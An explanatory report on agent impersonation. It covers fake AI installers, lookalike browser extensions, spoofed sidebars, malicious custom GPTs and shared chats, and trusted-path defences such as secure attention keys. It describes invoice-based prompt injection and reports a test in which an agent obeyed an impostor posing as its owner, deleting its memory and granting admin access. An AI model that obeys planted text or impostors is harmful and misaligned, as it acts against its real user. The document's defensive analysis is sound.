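# How users can verify they are instructing the genuine AI agent and not an imposter

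## What does it mean to know that you are instructing the genuine agent?

An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that carries out tasks for a user by operating tools, accounts or a computer. For example, an agent can open an invoice, log in to the user's bank and pay it, while a chatbot can only explain the invoice. People instruct agents by typing into an app or browser panel, speaking, messaging them in a chat service, or entering commands in a terminal, which is a text-only window. A stranger can imitate any of these channels. Someone who instructs an imposter gives it whatever they would have given the agent, and a stranger who poses as the user can command the agent itself. The user therefore needs good reason to believe they are instructing the agent they chose, and the agent needs good reason to treat an instruction as coming from its user.

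Long before AI agents existed, engineers faced the user's half of the problem, first with fake login screens on shared computers and later with fake websites.

### Agents and the models inside them

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents as systems that can make decisions and act with limited human supervision to pursue complex goals. An agent takes in an instruction, fetches further context, processes the result, may take an action, and returns a response. It may call its AI model many times while doing this. The model is separate from the agent. The model produces text, while the program around it holds the memory, tools and permissions.

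*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed products on the market at the end of 2025 and included the thirty that worked with little supervision, pursued high-level goals over several steps, could change things on a computer and coped with loosely worded tasks. Twelve were chat applications (including agents run from a terminal), five worked mainly through a browser or directly on the user's device, and thirteen were workflow platforms for businesses. Nearly all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. Developers sell access to these models, so an imposter can use one too, and a user can't tell who is running an agent from its fluent and competent answers.

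Consumer agents have since become available through more than one app. People can message Muse, which Meta launched in September 2026, in its own app or in WhatsApp (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). OpenAI's Dots followed three weeks later, and a user can reach the same Dot through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). Each additional channel is convenient for users but gives imposters another interface to copy.

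### One instruction along the control channel

Suppose a user has a plumber's invoice for 480 euros open in the browser and tells the agent in the side panel, "Pay this invoice." The control channel is everything the instruction passes through to reach the agent and everything the reply passes through on its way back.

The operating system receives key presses from the keyboard or sound from the microphone and passes them to whichever program is in the foreground. That program, here a browser panel, assembles a message from the user's words, the invoice and a token showing that the user logged in earlier. The message travels over an encrypted network connection to the provider's server. The server looks up the account, adds stored memory and a list of available tools, and gives all of this to the model. The model usually outputs a request for some action, such as opening the bank's website.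 The agent program performs the action and feeds the result back to the model. This repeats until the payment is ready. Then a question ("Pay 480 euros to this account?") or a report ("Paid") travels back through the server, the network, the panel and the operating system to the screen.

Tampering with the agent's messages to the user is as much a concern as tampering with the user's instructions. If other software can alter the agent's question on the screen, the user may approve a payment to a thief even though the original instruction reached the agent intact.

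Protection along this route is strongest in the middle, between the browser and the server. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind "https" addresses, has long encrypted this traffic and let the browser check the server's identity. But Ye, Smith and Anthony pointed out in *Trusted Paths for Browsers* (2005) that security protocols usually stop at a computer, although the services they protect extend to a human user. They built a web page that looked like a complete browser window, with a padlock and a fake certificate, but had no encrypted connection. They did not need to break the cryptography because the user could see only on-screen signs of its result, which a web page could imitate.

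TLS can authenticate both ends of a connection, but only for that connection. An agent's request often travels over several, passing through an orchestrating program, a tool gateway and an outside service. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that anything beyond the first stop can no longer identify who made the original call.

### Where an imposter can stand

The fake program is the imposter closest to the user. The user looks for a well-known agent, lands on a counterfeit download page and installs something else. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware*, an analysis of a security company's casework up to June 2026, includes a case in which a fake Claude site delivered a backdoor, a hidden way into the victim's computer.

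An imposter can also leave the genuine program in place and draw a fake panel over it. Kaspersky's *AI sidebar spoofing* describes how researchers did this in two AI browsers, Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas, with a malicious extension. The extension could intercept the user's questions and alter the answers.

Even when the program, the panel and the web address are all authentic, an account or service inside them may be an imposter. Keverenge (2026), in *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people*, reports that attackers used ChatGPT's feature for building custom chatbots to publish a fake model called "Plus 5.6" on the real ChatGPT site. It sent visitors to a fake security check that tricked them into running a malicious command. Similarly, anyone on a chat service can impersonate an agent by giving an account the agent's name and picture.

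Someone who controls the server could connect the user to a different model or to a simple script. Websites face a similar problem when agents visit them. Some now check cryptographic signatures on the traffic to identify the agent, but *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a scripted program can also use an authenticated agent identity, so the signature does not show that a language model is taking part. By the same reasoning, authenticating an agent's identity would not show a user that a language model is replying. This is an argument from principle, which is weaker evidence than a working attack.

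The last kind of imposter poses as the user to the real agent. In a test in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an attacker changed their display name on the chat service Discord to match the owner's. In the channel where the agent had already identified its owner, it checked the attacker's permanent user ID and refused to comply. When the attacker opened a new private channel, the agent accepted the false identity, deleted its own memory files and handed over administrative access.

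### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Human authentication relies on something a person is, has or knows, and *AI Identity* notes that behind these is a single body that persists and resists copying. An agent has no such body, and its provider may run thousands of identical copies. "The genuine agent" therefore has to mean the agent that the chosen provider runs for this user, with this user's memory and permissions. Whether a user is talking to that agent depends on four separate facts.

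| Question | What a "yes" establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the real interface? | The genuine app or panel drew what is on the screen and receives what the user types | Which account or service lies behind it |
| Is this the real service? | The messages reach the agent the user chose, run by the provider the user chose | Which model produces the answers |
| Is this the real model? | The answers come from the model the provider advertises | Whether the agent also takes orders from strangers |
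| Does the agent know it is me? | The agent can tell its user's instructions from other people's | Whether the user is looking at the agent's true replies |

People who opened "Plus 5.6" were using the real interface, and the address bar would have correctly confirmed that. They were mistaken about the service, because they took a stranger's creation for an OpenAI product. The owner in the Discord test could have answered yes to every question about interface, service and model and still have lost the agent's files. A fake panel creates the opposite problem, since the real agent may be perfectly able to recognise its user, but the user's words never reach it.

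The question about the model differs from the others in how much a user can do about it, and it usually matters less. A stranger who controls the interface gains a great deal of power over the user. A provider that quietly swapped in a cheaper model would be cheating the user but would gain little new power, because it already holds the user's data and acts in the user's name.

### Authentication, mutual authentication and the trusted path

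NIST's *Glossary* for digital identity defines authentication as the process by which someone proves possession and control of an authenticator tied to a particular account, such as a password or a device holding a key. Under this definition, only the user has to prove anything. In mutual authentication, the user and the service each prove their identity to the other. An ordinary web login comes close to this, since the browser checks the server and the human supplies the password. But nothing proves to the human that the box asking for the password belongs to the browser or the site.

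Security engineers distinguish a secure channel, which protects a link between machines, from a trusted path, which connects a person to a machine. NIST's *Secure channel* entry describes a path between two entities or components that keeps data confidential and unaltered, prevents the replay of old messages and includes mutual authentication. NIST's *trusted path* entry defines a mechanism through which a user communicates directly with a system's security functions, using an input device. Only the user or those functions can activate it, and it "cannot be imitated by untrusted software". Secure Programming for Linux and Unix HOWTO's *Trusted path* gives the traditional example of the problem, in which someone leaves a fake login screen running on a shared machine and it captures the next user's password. One classic remedy is a secure attention key, a key combination that only the operating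 system can receive.

To apply to agents, the definition must cover more than the operating system, and Ka-Ping Yee extended it that way in 2002. According to H-BRS's *Trusted Path* (2016), an entry in a repository of design principles, Yee asked for an unspoofable and faithful channel between the user and any entity trusted to "manipulate authorities on the user's behalf". Authorities are permissions, such as the power to delete a file or move money, so an AI agent with a bank login fits that description. "Unspoofable" and "faithful" are separate requirements, since a panel that no other software can copy may still misreport what the agent is about to do. In the chapters that follow, a trusted path is a channel between a user and a trusted program that other software can neither imitate nor tamper with.

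Many methods of proving identity depend on digital signatures. The signer's software generates two mathematically related numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a message *m*, the software combines it with the private key to produce a signature *s*. Anyone with the public key can then check *m* and *s* together. The check succeeds only if the matching private key produced *s* for exactly that message, so altering one digit of an invoice makes it fail. A signature does not hide the message or stop a thief from recording a signed message and sending it again. To prevent such reuse, the checking side often sends a fresh value, called a nonce, and requires a signature on it, which an old recording will not match. To link a public key to a name, a certificate authority signs a short document, called a certificate, stating whose key it is. These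 methods prove possession of a key, but they cannot prove that the holder is honest or that a person looking at a screen saw what the software checked.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed on December 5 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so the public does not know whether any common signature scheme is affected. They described no immediate threat and said the problem does not extend to NIST's newer post-quantum standards. Signature-based designs can switch to those standards without changing their logic.

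### What an imposter agent can do that a fake login page cannot

Fake login pages are used in phishing, in which an attacker lures someone to a counterfeit site and tricks them into revealing information, typically a password, that lets the attacker pose as them on the real site. The user has to enter something specific, and a wary user may wonder why.

An imposter agent hardly needs to ask for information, because users explain what they want done and attach the documents. Users also expect an agent to have wide access, so a request for it from a convincing copy would look routine. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) reports that both agents can reach emails, logins and calendar events. Some agents also read phone notifications.

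An imposter can also do harm through the advice it gives. SquareX's *AI Sidebar Spoofing* sets out three staged cases in which a fake Comet panel leads users to carry out a harmful step themselves. A user who asked how to sell cryptocurrency received sensible instructions with a link to a phishing page. Another asked for file-sharing sites and ended up granting an attacker's site full access to Gmail and Google Drive. A third asked how to install Homebrew, a tool for adding software to a Mac, and got the correct steps except for one command, which gave the attacker control of the machine. SquareX sells protection against this attack and staged the cases itself, so they show what is possible but not how often it happens. Criminals do seem to exploit users' trust in AI advice, though. IT Brew's *With shared AI chats, malware masquerades as help* (2025) covers a report by the security company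 Huntress on attackers who hid malicious instructions in ChatGPT conversations that posed as troubleshooting help.

A fake agent has none of the real agent's permissions and must persuade the user to grant them, but someone posing as the user can exploit the permissions the real agent already has. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes agents that operate a computer through its screen with the user's full privileges and without logging in again, so the records cannot separate the agent's actions from the user's. A victim might therefore struggle to show that anyone else was involved. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) treats the contact between user and agent as a security boundary, where attackers can exploit the user's trust in the agent or the agent's trust in the user.

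### Impersonation is not prompt injection

In prompt injection, the best-known attack on agents, malicious instructions cause the model to depart from its intended behaviour. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct injection, in which the person typing to the agent is the attacker, from indirect injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read. For example, the plumber's invoice could contain an instruction, in white type on a white background, to send the money to another account. If the agent obeys, the payment goes to the wrong account even though the interface, the service and the model are all genuine and the agent has correctly identified its user.

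A spoofed sidebar exploits the user's trust in the interface and does not rely on manipulating the AI, according to CyberInsider's *New AI sidebar spoofing attack impacts Comet and Atlas browsers*. It therefore needs a different defence from attacks that plant text for the genuine agent to read. Training a model to ignore planted text doesn't protect a user whose instructions never reach that model. Even perfect proof of the agent's identity would not stop the agent from following instructions hidden in white type on an invoice.

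Impersonation and prompt injection are most alike when a false user addresses the real agent, since in both cases the agent mistakes a stranger's words for its user's. The false user claims the user's place in the conversation, while injected text arrives in material for the task. In many agents, screenshots, downloaded files and tool output enter one context with no record of where each came from, according to *A Survey on Agentic Security*, so the model cannot tell words on a web page from its user's instructions. A signature on the user's instructions would let the surrounding program tell them apart, but the model would still read text injected into a document such as an invoice.

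## How do imposters get between people and their agents?

Most of the imposters that security companies documented in 2025 and 2026 caught people who were still looking for an agent. Others worked from inside the browser, and some published their fakes on the real websites of OpenAI and Anthropic. Criminals used nearly all of these methods against real targets. The exception is the spoofed sidebar, which interferes most directly with a conversation. Researchers staged it as a demonstration.

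### Fake apps and installers

People who want ChatGPT or Claude on their computer often search for it by name. Criminals buy adverts for those searches, or push their own pages up the results, and the link opens a copy of the provider's download page. In August 2026, Sophos published a review of a year of cases from its service that monitors customers' computers. It counted 38 cases with a real AI element. Attackers impersonated AI software in 30 of them, most often with fake installers, and used Claude's name as the lure in 26.

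A fake page can also give the user a command to run instead of a file to download. In a technique called InstallFix, the page shows a polished installation guide with a step where the user copies and runs a command that installs malware. InstallFix is a variant of ClickFix, in which the page displays an invented error or a "prove you are human" check and offers a command as the remedy. Palmer (2026), in *Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT*, explains that ClickFix often gets past a computer's protections because victims run the command themselves.

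Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* describes criminals who, from April 2026, bought Google adverts aimed at people searching for Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Perplexity and the code editor Cursor. Developers and other users of such tools make good targets because they are more likely to follow command-line instructions without suspicion. The adverts led to dozens of lookalike pages on a free hosting service, and the criminals kept replacing the pages to avoid being blocked.

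Fake download sites can show familiar signs of safety. Malwarebytes' *Fake ChatGPT download site infects Windows and Mac users with malware* (2026) examines a site with OpenAI-style branding, separate Windows and Mac installers and a valid padlock, which shows only that the connection to that address is encrypted. Hackread's *Fake ChatGPT Atlas Browser Used in ClickFix Attack to Steal Passwords* describes a sponsored search result that led to a copy of the download page for OpenAI's Atlas browser. The only visible clue that the page was fake was its address on Google Sites, Google's free website builder, which could easily reassure people who trust Google.

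A signature on a program has similar limits, since the signer may not be the company named on the download page. Ticong (2026) reports in *Fake ChatGPT and Claude GitHub Downloads Spread Yoba Malware* that criminals used signed files to infect Windows users looking for ChatGPT and Claude on GitHub, a site where developers share code.

A fake app can deliver the real service. Researchers at SonicWall analysed a program called "OpenAI Uncensored" that loaded the official ChatGPT website in a window while secretly using the computer to mine cryptocurrency. Its users were talking to the real ChatGPT, so nothing in the answers would have revealed that the app was fake. The developer of such a program could probably also read what people type into the window.

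Other criminals pose as the company behind the agent. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes emails sent under the name "ChatGPT" that warned recipients they would lose a paid subscription within seven days unless they entered new payment details. Microsoft detected 4,500 of these on May 5, almost all sent to South Africa, and counted as many as 100,000 emails in one day from the wider campaign. Victims gave the criminals their card details and personal information, but the criminals never came between them and the agent.

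### Lookalike browser extensions

A browser extension is a small program that adds features to a browser. Many extensions put an AI chat panel beside the page. People who install one expect it to have access to what they are reading, so it is hard to spot a fake by the access it requests.

OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* documents two such fakes. Their makers copied a legitimate sidebar extension from the company AITOPIA and added code to steal data. One, "Chat GPT for Chrome with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet & DeepSeek AI", had more than 600,000 users, and the other, "AI Sidebar with Deepseek, ChatGPT, Claude and more", had more than 300,000. Both provided a working chat panel, but when the user visited the real ChatGPT or DeepSeek website, they copied the questions and answers from the page. Every thirty minutes they sent this text to the attackers, along with the addresses of the user's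 open tabs. The extensions had asked for permission to collect "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data".

Anyone who checked the first extension's store listing would have had reason to trust it, because Google had given it a "Featured" badge, which the store says means that an extension follows recommended practices. Removing one of the two extensions opened a tab that advertised the other. OX reported both to Google on December 29, 2025, and they were still available the next day. They are no longer in the store, according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome Extensions With 900,000 Downloads Caught Stealing AI Chats*.

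Microsoft later detected the extensions' activity in more than 20,000 organisations. It found that users could refuse the data collection at first, but later updates switched it back on. It also saw some AI-driven browsers download the extensions without asking the user for explicit approval. The convincing names and descriptions may therefore have misled agents as well as people, in which case a genuine agent could choose an imposter as one of its tools.

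These two extensions eavesdropped on conversations with genuine services, and OX reported no tampering with the answers. A second campaign gave its operators more control over what users saw. In *AiFrame*, Kahllon traced 30 extensions that posed as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and general AI helpers to the same code and group of servers. The extension Kahllon examined in detail covered the current web page with a full-screen frame loaded from the operators' server, so they could change the interface and its behaviour at any time without submitting an update for Google to review. On request, the extension also sent them the text of the page the user was reading. Fifteen of the extensions targeted Gmail and could read the emails on the screen.

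Removing the extensions did not end the campaign. One disappeared from the store in February 2025, and an identical copy appeared two weeks later under a new name. SC Media's *'AiFrame' browser attacks continue with fake authenticator, converter extensions* reports that Google eventually removed the original group from its store, and that researchers then linked more extensions to the same operators.

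User reviews are not much of a safeguard either. Kaspersky advises people to read them before installing an extension, since malicious extensions tend to collect angry complaints. But a fake Perplexity extension that Sophos investigated averaged 4.7 stars across 67 reviews and was listed as having 10,000 users. It redirected users' searches through the attackers' website, and four Sophos customers had installed it.

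### A fake panel in place of the real one

The lookalike extensions appeared under their own names, as products the user had chosen to add. AI sidebar spoofing goes further by imitating the browser's own panel. SquareX published a demonstration of this attack in October 2025.

1. The user installs a malicious extension, which may pose as something unrelated, such as a password manager. Alternatively, the attacker takes over a legitimate extension and modifies it.
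2. The extension requests permission to read and change data on the websites the user visits, and to store data in the browser. SecurityWeek's *AI Sidebar Spoofing Puts ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Other Browsers at Risk* passes on SquareX's point that many popular extensions need the same permissions.
3. When the user opens a new tab, the extension adds code to the page that draws a copy of the browser's AI panel.
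4. The user types a question. The extension forwards it to a real AI model and displays the reply. SquareX used Google's Gemini for this, Kaspersky explains.
5. If the question concerns a subject the attacker has chosen in advance, the extension changes part of the reply.

Because of the relay in step 4, a user can't detect the fake by asking it hard questions. The attacker needs to interfere only when a question offers something worth stealing, so the panel could work perfectly for weeks.

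In two of SquareX's three staged cases, the attack could have succeeded even if the victim had taken sensible precautions. The fake cryptocurrency exchange asked for the two-factor authentication code as well as the password, which would have let the attacker log in. The file-sharing site sent the user to Google's genuine login page, then requested access to the user's files and email, including permission to send messages.

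OpenAI had blocked the agent in Atlas from running code in the browser, downloading files or installing extensions. SecurityWeek notes that these limits have little effect when an attacker persuades the human to act.

SquareX says its tests succeeded in Brave, Edge and Firefox as well as Comet. Its finding on Atlas came from early testing outside the original research, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). SC Media's *AI browser risks demonstrated by PoC sidebar spoofing attack* adds that SquareX reported the problem to Perplexity and had received no reply when it published. An attacker could also build a fake panel into a website instead of using the extension, but the panel would then appear only on that site.

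The technical claim is credible because an extension with these permissions can change almost anything on a page. SquareX's press release, carried in CPO Magazine's *AI Sidebar Spoofing Attack* (2025), describes "pixel-perfect replicas" of the real panels. The company, which sells a defence, argued that users would therefore probably believe the replicas were real, but it ran no user study. It is unknown how many people would notice something odd, such as a second panel or one that opens at the wrong moment.

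Kaspersky called the attack "only theoretical" in November 2025. The AiFrame extensions came close to it by covering web pages with an interface that strangers controlled remotely, but Kahllon describes them collecting data and does not report that they altered advice. A flaw in Chrome's Gemini panel is a different problem because it affected the genuine panel (see the chapter on windows and browser panels).

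### Imposters on the genuine domain

The usual advice for avoiding fake sites is to check the address. Sophos, for example, recommends installing AI tools only from the vendor's confirmed domain. This works against most fake download pages, but AI companies also let users publish material on the companies' own websites. Criminals have used three kinds of this material: custom GPTs, which are customised chatbots that ChatGPT users can build and offer to others; conversations shared through public links; and artifacts, which are small web pages or apps that Claude generates and its users can publish.

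The clearest case of an imposter posing as the agent itself is "Plus 5.6", a custom GPT on chatgpt.com whose name resembled that of an official model. The security company Huntress reported it in September 2026. Some victims reached it through a sponsored Google result after searching for "chatgpt". Keverenge reports that the chatbot gave essentially the same reply to whatever they typed, saying that ChatGPT was having availability problems and that a "backup domain" was open. The link led to a fake security check on Google Sites that copied the style of the internet company Cloudflare. The resulting malware could search files, record the screen and listen through the microphone. OpenAI removed the chatbot by September 25, but within two days researchers had found another from the same campaign.

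Plus 5.6 had the right address and surroundings, and it used the same excuse to avoid answering people and to send them elsewhere, so it did not need to imitate ChatGPT's abilities.

Attackers used shared conversations earlier, in the fake troubleshooting help that Huntress reported in December 2025. A Mac user who searched for a way to free disk space found, high in the results, conversations with ChatGPT and with Grok, xAI's assistant. The assistants were genuine and so, in a sense, were the conversations, but Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* explains that the attackers had steered each assistant into a conversation that ended with a malicious "fix", then published it and pushed the link up the search rankings.

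The criminals whom Trend Micro had followed since April 2026 also began using shared chats on claude.ai on May 6, and from May 21 all the activity Trend Micro observed took place there. Their Google adverts linked directly to chats containing fake Apple Support instructions to paste in a command. Trend Micro saw at least 45 such chats in the first phase and at least 61 in the second. Anthropic banned the accounts, disabled the chats and began adding protections to the sharing feature.

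In another campaign, which Push Security disclosed on May 29, attackers made a shared ChatGPT page look like a message from the site. *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* (2026), a notice from Azerbaijan's computer emergency response team, explains that the attackers had ChatGPT display a web page they had designed. The page claimed that heavy traffic had taken the web version offline and urged visitors to download the desktop app. Its download button led to a cloned download page, outside OpenAI's domain, that delivered malware.

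In July 2026 criminals published a Claude artifact that looked like the download page for Anthropic's desktop app and advertised it on Bing. The page infected at least 29 organisations in two days and drew more than 7,000 views before Anthropic removed it, according to TechRadar's *Hackers hid dangerous malware on a page hidden in Anthopic's Claude.ai domain*. Anthropic labels every public artifact as user-generated and unverified. The label evidently did not protect everyone, though no one has published figures on how many visitors read it.

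Checking the address fails in these cases because an address identifies the domain that served the page, but not who wrote the content. On most company websites the company wrote the content too, so people assume that anything on a company's domain comes from the company. That assumption can be wrong wherever outsiders can publish. Readers of a social network are used to this and do not mistake a stranger's post for a statement by the network. The difference is harder to see on an AI service, because a stranger's custom GPT or shared chat appears in the same design as the company's own product. Security Boulevard's *Threat Actors Abuse ChatGPT Chats to Host Fake Outage Page, Deliver Malware* (2026) quotes a researcher's warning that even a cautious user who checks the link first "will see nothing suspicious".

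A well-informed user could recognize a link to one of Claude's shared chats by the word "share" after the domain, but users would have to know how each provider names its pages. Browser warnings and security filters have similar difficulty because they often rely on a site's reputation, and blocking claude.ai would also block the real agent. Even a genuine confirmation dialog can mislead users, because an attacker who controls some of its text can make a harmful action look harmless.

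### How common is agent impersonation?

Security companies have published many figures, but these measure different things, and none measures the share of users who have dealt with an imposter. The largest figures are installation counts. The two extensions in OX's report had 900,000 downloads, which SecurityWeek said "potentially" represent as many affected people. The number of people may be lower because one person can install an extension twice or install both. The AiFrame total of about 260,000 includes an extension with 80,000 installations and the copy that replaced it, with 50,000, so anyone who moved from the first to the second is counted twice.

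Trend Micro writes of more than 2,000 victims, but its weekly figures, which total 2,530, are for visits to malicious pages. About 17 percent of those visits were to pages unconnected with AI tools, such as fake Mac cleaning utilities, and a visitor who closed the page without running the command was not harmed. In the Plus 5.6 case, Huntress investigated at least 40 incidents linked to the fake security check but, according to Keverenge, could confirm only two that began with the custom GPT.

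*Fake AI Attacks Target US Firms* (Sultan, 2026) reports on 1,258 submissions to ANY.RUN, a service that opens suspicious files and links on an isolated computer. The submissions show that fake ChatGPT and Claude downloads and setup guides were circulating widely enough for many people to send in samples. But people choose what to submit, and several can submit the same file, so the total isn't a count of victims or separate attacks.

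Sophos provides the closest available figure to a rate of impersonation. *Does Sophos' Agentic SOC Data Change the MDR Conversation?* (Montenegro, 2026) reports that the company's monitoring service had 40,000 customers in May 2026, so its 30 impersonation cases work out to roughly one per 1,300 customers in a year. Those cases were a small part of the work of Sophos's analysts, who investigate thousands of incidents annually (Sophos, 2026). Impersonation is therefore not necessarily a common cause of break-ins, even though it dominated the cases that involved AI. The true rate could well be higher, because the review began with 86 cases tagged as involving AI and would have missed most untagged ones. People at home may also fare worse than the organisations in the review, which pay for protection.

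The figures are even less informative about other channels. These companies monitor downloads, web traffic and infected computers. A cloned voice or a fake account in a chat app may leave no trace there, and a stranger giving orders to someone's real agent wouldn't either.

The confirmed attacks involve two kinds of deception. In most of them, attackers used the agent's name as bait for ordinary malware, and the imposter never took an instruction. The lookalike extensions did work as assistants, on a large scale, but the published findings about them concern stolen data. There is so far no evidence that criminals have changed an agent's answers to steer its user. This is only weakly reassuring, because a victim of such an attack would have typed the password or run the command personally, and an investigator might find nothing to connect that decision with a false answer in a side panel.

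## Does a secure attention key work, and do people use it?

If the operating system is intact, pressing a secure attention key defeats a fake login screen, but the key gives no protection when the user forgets to press it. Windows no longer requires the key by default, and in experiments many people typed real passwords into windows they had not opened.

### The fake login screen

In login spoofing, an attacker leaves a fake login screen running on a shared computer to capture passwords. After capturing one, the program shows an error message and exits to the real login screen, so the victim can mistake the failure for a typing error. In *Secure attention key*, Hotz (2013) pointed out to the developers of the login program for GNOME, a Linux desktop, that schools and libraries are natural places for this attack because people leave computers unattended there. A web page in full-screen mode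 can also imitate a login screen.

An attacker's program can draw anything the genuine login program can, so a more elaborate login screen would not help. The Orange Book, the US Department of Defense's 1985 standard for evaluating secure computers, instead regulated how communication with the system begins. Systems in its class B2 had to offer a trusted path for logging in, with communications "initiated exclusively by a user." The stricter class B3 extended the path to other moments when users had to be certain of reaching the system's security functions, such as a change of security level, and required it to be "unmistakably distinguishable from other paths".

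The most important rule is that only the user can open the trusted path. Pressing a key that only the real system can respond to gives the user evidence that the login screen that follows is genuine. A login screen that appears by itself provides no such evidence, however perfect it looks. If the system could open the path unasked, users would have to judge every login screen by its looks.

### What happens when someone presses Ctrl+Alt+Delete

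In Windows the attention key is Ctrl+Alt+Delete, and a component called Winlogon handles it. Microsoft's *Initializing Winlogon* describes the arrangement, which works as follows.

1. When Winlogon starts, it registers Ctrl+Alt+Delete with the system. It does so before any application can, so no other program is in a position to intercept the combination.
2. Winlogon creates three desktops, which here means separate sets of windows that take turns on the screen. One is for logging in and other secure dialogs, one is for the user's programs, and one is for the screen saver.
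3. When the user presses the keys, Winlogon receives the event and switches the screen to the login desktop.
4. The user types the password there, while the ordinary programs remain on their own desktop.

Winlogon also sets the permissions on these desktops. According to Microsoft's *Responsibilities of Winlogon*, the logged-in user has full access to the application desktop, while the system has full access to all the desktops. Malware running as an ordinary program has only the user's permissions, so it can't draw on the login desktop, often called the secure desktop.

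The reserved keys and the separate desktop block different attacks. Without the reserved keys, a fake login program could catch the key press and respond with its own screen. Without the separate desktop, malware could wait for the genuine password box to open and then cover it with a copy.

An attacker can still use malware to display a password box that doesn't mention Ctrl+Alt+Delete. Pressing the keys anyway will bring up the genuine screen, but a user who types into the box will give the attacker their password. Windows can't prevent this, because typing into an ordinary program is normal. The key also doesn't protect users if an attacker has altered Windows itself. Separate devices, covered in a later chapter, are meant for that case.

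### Two attention keys for Linux

*Linux Secure Attention Key (SAK) handling* (Morton, 2001) describes the older Linux key as a way to kill every program that could be posing as the login screen. When a user presses it, the kernel, the core of the operating system, ends all programs that have the console (the machine's own keyboard and screen) open. An administrator has to set the key up first (Morton suggests Ctrl+Alt+Pause), and users have to learn to press it before they log in.

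The key also kills harmless background programs, which sometimes hold the console open. Lennart Poettering, a developer of the Linux system software systemd, adds that at an unlucky moment it can kill the process the whole system depends on. He also considers the key fairly easy to get around, because an attacker with access to the console can reopen it immediately after the kill.

In December 2024, systemd gained a replacement secure attention key that works more like the one in Windows. A background service detects Ctrl+Alt+Shift+Esc, whichever session is on the screen, and signals the login program to switch to the genuine login screen. The user's session keeps running but loses control of the keyboard, mouse and screen. Administrators can turn the feature off, according to LWN's *Systemd 257 released* (2024).

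Poettering warned that the new key would become useful only once each desktop's login program supported it. The encyclopedia entry *Secure attention key* lists support in GNOME's login program from version 47. That version came out more than a decade after Hotz's request, which was listed in GNOME's bug tracker as a low-priority enhancement.

### Windows made the key optional

Most Windows users can now log in without pressing Ctrl+Alt+Delete. By default, Windows does not require the key on stand-alone computers, and since Windows 8 it has not required it on computers in a company's managed network either, according to Microsoft's *Policy CSP LocalPoliciesSecurityOptions*. Even in Windows 2000, the Professional edition did not require the key by default, though the server edition did, according to a Microsoft reference for that system.

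Microsoft's *Interactive logon* explains that the option to sign in without the key helps people with certain physical impairments, who find it difficult to press three keys at once. It also warns that without the key, malware can imitate the sign-in box and capture the password, so it recommends requiring the key. The page's table says that client computers require the key by default, but the policy reference is more specific about versions.

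Making the key optional weakens it even for people who know about it. A password box that appears without Ctrl+Alt+Delete looks wrong only to users whose computers always require it. Other users would have to remember to press the keys even though the genuine system doesn't require them to.

### Fake password windows, tested on 504 people

Computers also ask for passwords after the user has logged in, for example when someone installs software. These requests typically appear without the user pressing an attention key. *Operating System Framed in Case of Mistaken Identity* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2012) measured how many people would type their computer password into a fake request.

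The researchers recruited 504 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them a dollar each to review three games on outside websites. Two of the sites were real, and the researchers secretly ran the third. That site displayed a message that it was preparing the game or needed extra software, then drew a password window inside the web page that imitated the participant's own operating system. Some Windows users saw a copy of User Account Control, which asks for approval when a program wants administrator powers. Others saw a copy of a plainer credentials window that Windows programs can call up. Mac users saw a copy of the Mac's installation password window, and about half of them first saw a notice describing the software.

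The researchers could not test the passwords, since logging in to someone's computer would have been a crime. The page recorded only how many characters each person typed. In a questionnaire, the researchers then asked whether the password was genuine. If someone said no, they asked for permission to upload it, which gave anyone who had falsely said no a reason to admit it. Of the 142 people who typed something, 95 said it was their real password. Nine others said it was not but refused to share it, so the true number may be slightly higher.

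| Fake window | People who gave a genuine password |
|---|---|
| Windows User Account Control | 57 of 192 (30%) |
| Windows credentials window | 17 of 93 (18%) |
| Mac password window, after an installation notice | 8 of 101 (8%) |
| Mac password window, without a notice | 4 of 92 (4%) |
| User Account Control, repeated with new participants | 41 of 199 (21%) |

The table leaves out a small extra group of Windows users whom the researchers did not ask to enlarge their browser windows, and the attack worked at least as well on them. Removing the cancel button made no significant difference, and the gap between the two kinds of Windows prompt could also have been due to chance. The researchers put more work into the Windows fakes and offered Mac and Windows users different software, so the results do not show that Mac users are more careful.

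Windows shows genuine User Account Control prompts on the secure desktop and dims the rest of the screen to set them apart. The fake prompt did not dim the screen, yet nearly a third of the people who saw it gave up their password. Showing genuine prompts in a protected place cannot stop fake ones from appearing elsewhere, and users accustomed to unannounced requests have little reason to question another.

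Many of those who withheld their password had not noticed the attack. Of the 356 people asked, 173 (49 percent) said they had suspected that the window was an attempt to steal their password. The paper's introduction puts this share at 35.3 percent, but the paper gives counts only for the higher figure. More people, 209, had worried that the software might harm their computer, and 180 had not known which name and password to enter. One participant who didn't know the administrator's password wrote, "I probably would have entered it and not thought anything about it." People like this would be vulnerable if they wanted the software or knew the password.

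A few participants found ways to check. One Mac user opened an overview of all windows and saw that the password box existed only inside the browser. This resembles an attention key, since the user started the check and the operating system displayed a view that the web page could not alter. Others relied on flaws such as an off-centre window or an empty username field, which a more careful attacker could fix.

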